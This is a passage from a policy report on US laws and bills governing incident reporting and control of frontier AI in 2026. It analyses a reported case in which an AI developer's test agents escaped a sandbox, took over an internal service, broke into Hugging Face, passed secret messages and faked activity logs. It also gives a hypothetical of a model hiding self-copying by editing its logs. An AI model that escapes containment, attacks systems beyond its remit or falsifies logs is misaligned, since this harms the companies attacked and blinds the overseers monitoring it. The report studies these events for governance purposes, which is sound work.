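- the results of safety tests, and the measures taken in response

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These included models that could automate hacking or use deception to evade human control. A developer still had the duty even if it added safeguards to the public version of its model.

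The order's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied only until the department wrote a fuller definition. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to train a model at the threshold. Officials would therefore have known where the largest training runs could take place and which companies were planning them.

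President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the duty no longer existed when the summer's incidents occurred. It would have given officials early information about models like the internal one OpenAI was testing in July, including how well they could find and exploit software flaws. But it covered plans, security measures and test results, and did not clearly require a developer to report that a model had broken into another company.

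The revocation left the Defense Production Act unchanged. A later president could try to use it to require similar reports if the relevant parts are still in force, since most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. A developer might then argue in court that a law about defence production does not justify routine supervision of commercial AI. A law from Congress specifically requiring the reports would avoid that argument.

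### Purchasing power and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can set conditions on what it buys. It could, for example, refuse to buy from developers that do not report incidents. In 2026 the Pentagon instead used its purchasing power in a dispute over what the military could do with Anthropic's model Claude.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

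The response went well beyond ending a contract. Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from dealing with it even on work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon also ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

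Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In March the San Francisco court temporarily blocked the bans and one of the designations. The government appealed on 2 April, and the next day the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many agencies, said it was restoring Anthropic's earlier status, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August the San Francisco court set aside the designation it had blocked, after finding the record behind the government's actions "slim".

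The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, ruling two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a national-security risk. It reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

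As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the broader bans have so far failed in court. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal the San Francisco ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear its case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said on 20 November that they would probably grant the request, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

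Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty when the maker of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful uses. That explains why the Pentagon might choose another supplier, but not why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

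The designation came four months before the July break-ins and concerned terms of use, but it shows the limits of federal purchasing as a safety tool. The government can stop using a model and make some contractors do the same, but the developer can still train the model, test it and sell it to others. A contract could require a developer to report incidents, including those involving internal models, but companies can refuse contract terms, as Anthropic did, losing a large customer.

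### The tools compared

The table compares how these tools apply to a developer whose model breaks its limits before release. The tools that can stop a developer's activity generally require an investigation or lawsuit first, so none works as quickly as the June export-control letter.

| Tool | Does it reach internal models? | Does it require a report? | Can it stop an activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
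| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes, if the model enters someone else's computer and a court finds the required intent | No | Yes, through prosecution or a court order |
| CISA's binding directives | No | Only from federal agencies | Only within federal agencies |
| Treasury clearinghouse | No, only software flaws that models find | No | No |
| CIRCIA | Possibly, if the incident affects the developer's own systems | Yes, within 72 hours, once the rule takes effect | No |
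| Securities law | Yes, if the incident is material to investors | Yes, to investors | It can delay a share sale, but not a test |
| Consumer protection law | Yes | Only if the FTC orders one | Yes, through a settlement or court order |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, under the 2023 order | Not since January 2025 | No, under the 2023 order |
| Government purchasing | Only if a contract says so | Only if a contract says so | Only government use and related contract work |

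## State laws that require incident reports

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only state with a law in force that required frontier developers to report safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed that law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027 and use the same definition of a reportable incident.

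### Which developers SB 53 covers

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. President Biden used the same threshold in 2023. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

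Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A large developer that breaks any of these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The act sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report an incident.

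The reporting duty applies only to incidents that involve frontier models, but the act encourages developers to also report incidents that involve less heavily trained models.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Weight theft: someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
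- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

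A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

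The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. Suppose a developer asks a model to tidy up some code, and the model edits its activity logs to hide that it has copied itself to another server. The developer would have to report this if it showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The same conduct would be exempt if the developer had set up the task to test whether the model would falsify its logs.

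Late amendments to the bill limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. The committee said the changes addressed opponents' concerns.

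The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the act covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its review covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what developers must report.

### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

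A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Both deadlines start when an incident is discovered, so they don't make detection any faster. Anthropic found its model's January 2026 intrusion in August, so even if the intrusion had been reportable, the company would have had 15 days from then to report it.

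The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The act does not expressly let the office demand more detail, although a developer may amend its report. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

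Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This report may show how common serious incidents are without revealing which companies had them.

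If federal rules or guidance set equivalent or stricter reporting standards, the act lets the office allow developers to follow those instead.

### Internal models and whistleblowers

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Few other American rules give a government regular information about unreleased models.

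The summaries have two weaknesses. First, developers have an incentive to do fewer or less thorough assessments so that they have less to summarise, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Second, the act's provision on sharing information mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports but not these summaries, which the office must restrict to staff who need to see them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions puzzling, because internal assessments are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security.

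The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

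These rules could have mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI staff were seeing agents break their limits. A safety employee with reasonable cause to believe that the tests posed a catastrophic risk could have reported this to the attorney general without waiting for a reportable incident. But reasonable cause would have been hard to show before the agents had harmed anyone outside the company.

### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

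OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. The company has not published how much computing power it used to train the two models, but both were among the most capable of their time, so this analysis assumes they exceeded the threshold.

The intrusion does not fit the weight theft category. The agents took credentials and accessed internal datasets, but there are no reports that they took a frontier model's weights, and nobody was physically hurt.

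The incident comes closer to meeting the act's definition of catastrophic harm, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the act describes. But the harm was far below the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The act does not define "loss of control", but the agents' escape also looks like one in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet and did not know for days that they had attacked another company. But this category requires death or bodily injury, so the intrusion does not qualify under it either.

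Only deception remains, and here the answer is uncertain because the intrusion has to meet all three parts of the definition.

The definition requires that the agents used deceptive techniques to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena analysed the case in July, they thought the agents might just have used every available means to finish their task, and the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide. Stronger evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faked logs can mislead anyone who relies on them to monitor a model, so this part of the definition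 now looks easier to meet. OpenAI could still argue that the agents did not intend to deceive anyone, and the act does not say whether intent matters.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured how well models could exploit software flaws. As far as anyone outside the company knows, OpenAI did not design the test to bring out deception or an attack on a real business, so this exclusion probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

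The hardest question is whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But one could reasonably argue that it did, because this category requires a demonstration of risk, not actual harm. Hundreds of agents had just escaped, cooperated and attacked a real company without instructions, and the same abilities could hurt many people if directed at a hospital or a water system. However, the act gives no baseline for measuring an increase, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk.

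The intrusion therefore clearly falls outside three of the categories but arguably fits the fourth. If it does, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after finding the stolen credentials on 20 July. On 21 July, OpenAI had already told the public more than the state's form would have required.

An earlier report would have been more useful, but the act might not have required one in time. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that event had been reportable, the deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. A report on the hidden communication that staff saw around 26 May would have been due about 10 June, a month before the intrusion. But OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident, because its leaders did not understand what the communication meant.

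### The hearing of 10 August

Two California Assembly committees questioned developers and state officials on 10 August, and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) has the transcript. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, did not answer yes or no. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He also acknowledged that the incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty.

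Snow did not explain which part of the definition the intrusion did not meet. Bauer-Kahan asked mainly about the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and no one at the hearing discussed deception, the one category that might apply. The committees' background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also described the act as requiring reports only of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

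Snow also spoke about two weeks before the public learned that agents had faked their logs. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, was more cautious and said he could not give a legal classification until the company finished its investigation. In September, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The statement is correct, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the act.

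Snow's testimony is good evidence of how the responsible office reads the law, but it does not bind the attorney general or a court. Arnold and Llerena say the answer is unclear, which fits the text better. They also object that the definition is hard to apply, because a developer must know whether a model was deceptive or had become more dangerous to tell whether SB 53 requires a report, and finding that out often takes an investigation.

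The act's training threshold leaves another gap. At the hearing, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, said one of the models in the company's July disclosure was not a frontier model. She suggested that lawmakers consider whether the threshold was still right, since less capable models were also doing dangerous things. If lawmakers changed only the definition of an incident, the act would still not require companies to report incidents involving such models.

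Snow said that since the incidents his office had briefed developers on their duties, and that it was still evaluating the thresholds. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts would probably be more useful than anything the act produced. Her comparison is fair for OpenAI's long technical report, but companies choose what goes into such accounts. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They had also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

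### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena found that the three states define a critical safety incident identically.

The state laws differ mainly in timing and oversight. The RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

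| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Definition of a critical safety incident | Weight theft, catastrophic harm, loss of control or deception | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Not confirmed |
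| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Not confirmed |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Would the Hugging Face intrusion count? | Unclear; state officials say no | Not in July 2026, before the law took effect; unclear for a similar incident in 2027 | Not in July 2026, before the law took effect; unclear for a similar incident in 2027 |

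A shorter deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July would probably have fallen outside the definition in all three states, because the intrusions injured nobody and Anthropic did not describe its models as deceiving the company. If the incidents had been reportable, with a 72-hour deadline counted from detection, officials would have heard of them by July 27, three days before the public did.

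Audits could do more than incident reports because they do not depend on a developer deciding that an incident must be reported. An auditor checking whether a company follows its safety framework might ask why staff kept running a test after agents had escaped. No such audit has taken place yet, and the value of these audits will depend on how much access auditors get.

California's interpretation could influence New York and Illinois, since their laws use the same words. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Officials or judges in New York or Illinois could still read the deception category more broadly.

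### Enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned a safety framework, not an incident report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not added them.

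OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model with high cyber capability could also work autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general has not announced a penalty in the case.

The dispute shows how much the act leaves to developers. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, but the developer writes that framework and can argue for a lenient reading of an unclear passage. The developer can also change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

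Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mission Local. If Bonta decided the intrusion was reportable, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the missing report. That would be a small sum for OpenAI, but a court ruling on the deception category would clarify what every developer has to report.

States without a reporting law have relied on older powers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding an account of the intrusion. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the states also told OpenAI in their letter to stop the kind of testing that had led to the intrusion. Alabama then opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated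 the state's consumer protection laws. Such laws can cover conduct outside SB 53's definition, but officials can use them only after learning of an incident some other way.

No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report in California, but the reports are confidential, and Snow did not directly answer whether any had been filed. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. The first yearly report from the Office of Emergency Services should make this clearer.

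### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, a month after admitting its role in the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cited a Politico report that no other major developer had yet called for changes to the act. OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI did.

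OpenAI wanted the act to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as cases in which a model could get past an outside organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential data. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

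This definition would remove the need to prove physical injury, deception or catastrophic risk. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which had embarrassed OpenAI, and probably the intrusions by Anthropic's models. But it would not give officials much warning of the next incident. It would miss the warning signs inside OpenAI, because the service that agents took over on 5 July belonged to OpenAI and not to a third party. It would probably also exclude the edits to the German wiki and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, since neither is known to have exposed confidential information.

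Some people suspected that OpenAI also wanted to burden its competitors, including Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared. He told Fortune that continuous monitoring would require staff, technology and review committees, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The result could be a regulatory "moat" around the established developers. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs. By August it had paid for new safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so a legal requirement would make rivals bear similar costs.

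Kimura answered that the rules could protect OpenAI's position and still be necessary. The existing thresholds also weaken the suspicion that the rules would protect OpenAI. SB 53 does not cover a start-up that has not used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and lawmakers could limit the new monitoring duty to companies with revenue above $500 million. The cost would then most likely fall on OpenAI's large rivals, which can afford it. A developer with little revenue but a very large training run would be a harder case.

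Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group whose sister organisation sponsored SB 53, mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for the act but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to hear it from OpenAI. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, noting that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The text of an amendment matters more to the public than OpenAI's motives, but those motives are a reason to check what a company's preferred definition leaves out.

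### California's response

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature did not pass the amendments before the session ended. Separately, Newsom ordered state agencies in mid-September to draw up AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order can prepare the state for incidents, but it does not change the statutory definition of which incidents developers must report.

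By then, the veto of SB 1047 was in dispute. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. In July, he had told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but that more work remained. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in defending both bills. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

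The Assembly's privacy committee returned to the subject on 27 October in its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. Lawmakers questioned company executives and outside experts and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, as Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

California lawmakers introduced new bills on 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 builds on SB 53 and is co-authored by the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1 as a clear improvement but says it has technical problems to fix. SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, goes much further. It would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. According to White, in *California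 state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, lawmakers will begin work on the bills in earnest on 4 January 2027. By then the New York and Illinois laws will have taken effect with the definition that California is reconsidering.

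## What Congress and the White House did after the disclosures

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, House members introduced two bipartisan bills on frontier AI. By early December, Congress had enacted neither, and the White House still preferred voluntary arrangements. Much of the apparent response to the incidents had begun before the public knew about them.

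### The first three weeks

The administration said little at first. The White House, the Commerce Department and CISA did not respond to a request for comment the day after OpenAI's admission, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

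In a speech at the Black Hat security conference on 4 August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross presented the administration's flexible network of industry contacts as the way to handle a breach, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He contrasted this with a government that writes rules "in a vacuum". Three days later, President Trump complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

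Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called on 22 July for safety testing and disclosure of security incidents to be mandatory. On 10 August, Casar and Representative Doris Matsui led 29 House Democrats in a letter to OpenAI, and 22 wrote to Anthropic. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its safety controls. They cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. They asked Anthropic what safety protocols it had introduced since its models broke into three companies' systems. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the lawmakers asked both companies exactly how the agents had escaped.

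The letters called for congressional hearings, but Democrats were in the minority and could not schedule hearings or issue subpoenas. Companies are not obliged to reply to a letter from individual members. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August publicly addressed some of the same issues, including the alerts its staff had missed. But the independent investigators had not agreed to examine most of what the lawmakers asked about safeguards. Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and will then be able to call the companies to testify.

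The letters also went only to companies that had already published accounts of their incidents. Google had not yet disclosed its own break-ins, so lawmakers did not question it about them for more than a month. Other developers might notice this delay when deciding whether to disclose their own incidents.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would make companies keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The department would act through CISA, which would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules.

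The bill covers systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company might argue that a new model is exempt at first because it had no revenue the year before. CISA could close that gap, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

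Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means that a system has done one of the following:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- acted in a way its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage
- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
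- pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could later go to a federal appeals court. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

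Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the kill-switch bill would close a gap because no law guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But developers can usually switch off models that run on their own servers. Anthropic did so less than five hours after the June export-control letter. OpenAI could also have stopped its tests in July, but its leaders did not understand the warnings, so a duty to report might have helped more than a kill switch.

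However, the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face. Its definition covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and that one of the models was unreleased. A regulator could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment before they reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's test was still running.

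In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. He may have more influence in the new Congress, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November.

### The FRONTIER Act

The other bill of 23 July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), goes much further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with two more members from each party. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

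The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to oversee companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their duties would grow with their size:

- Every frontier developer would report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and send regular summaries of the risks from its internal models.
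- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months.

The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, and the verification organisation would judge whether that framework was good enough. This second check would address a weakness of California's law, which largely lets developers set their own standards.

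The FRONTIER Act uses the same four categories of critical safety incident as California's SB 53, but theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The Act exempts some behaviour during tests from the deception category, but not from the loss-of-control category.

OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If that period began when OpenAI discovered the stolen credentials on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July. If the takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, also counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due before the Hugging Face breach began. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that it had contained the problem by taking the service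 offline.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, and could ask for a hearing afterward, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, with renewals, and the secretary would have to publish it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

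The bill would replace some of the improvisation behind the June export-control letter to Anthropic. Commerce's new power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is as high as SB 53's. Officials could still use export law again by citing a lesser risk or another ground, such as access by foreign militaries. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one followed, so a model could be unavailable for longer than the 18 days that Fable 5 was.

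### Proposals from before the July disclosures

Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, had also drafted a separate bill on incident reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is dated 23 June, almost a month before OpenAI's admission. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about events such as a model trying to deceive its operators or get unauthorised access to a computer system. Commerce would first have to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety.

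Developers would also have to report some near misses. Suppose a model tries to enter a power company's network and fails only because the company is replacing its servers that day. The developer would have to report the attempt if a serious incident had been reasonably likely, because luck, not the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm. The bill would also require reports of dangerous capabilities, even if nothing had gone wrong.

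In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or penalise the company, except to enforce the reporting duty. A company could still face a lawsuit based on other evidence. This protection addresses the fear that honest reports will help plaintiffs and prosecutors, but it limits what regulators can do with the most detailed account they are likely to get.

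The bill exempts behaviour that arises solely because a test was designed to elicit it, if customers are not using the model and it would not be expected to behave that way in deployment. The Hugging Face breach would probably not qualify, because customers were already using one of the two models and OpenAI had not asked either model to attack a real company.

Before OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed requiring companies with the most powerful models to submit them to the NSA for testing before release. After the admission, he spoke with OpenAI employees and said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was necessary. But his plan, like the voluntary scheme, would test models before release without checking the developers' own test environments.

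| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Moran (Republican) |
| Enforcing agency | Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce, with the Justice Department and state attorneys general | Commerce |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 7 days, or less for an imminent or continuing risk |
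| Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach? | Doubtful, because of the testing exclusion | Probably, as a loss of control | Probably, if Commerce had designated the models |
| Could officials order a shutdown? | Yes | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| Would it override state safety laws? | No | Yes, in the July version | No |

### The dispute over state laws

The conflict over state AI laws began well before the incidents. Republican lawmakers tried in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing these laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump signed an order against state regulation the next month, and Lieu's office replied that "only Congress can establish" a national framework that overrides state laws. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to establish one, according to Manatt's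 *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

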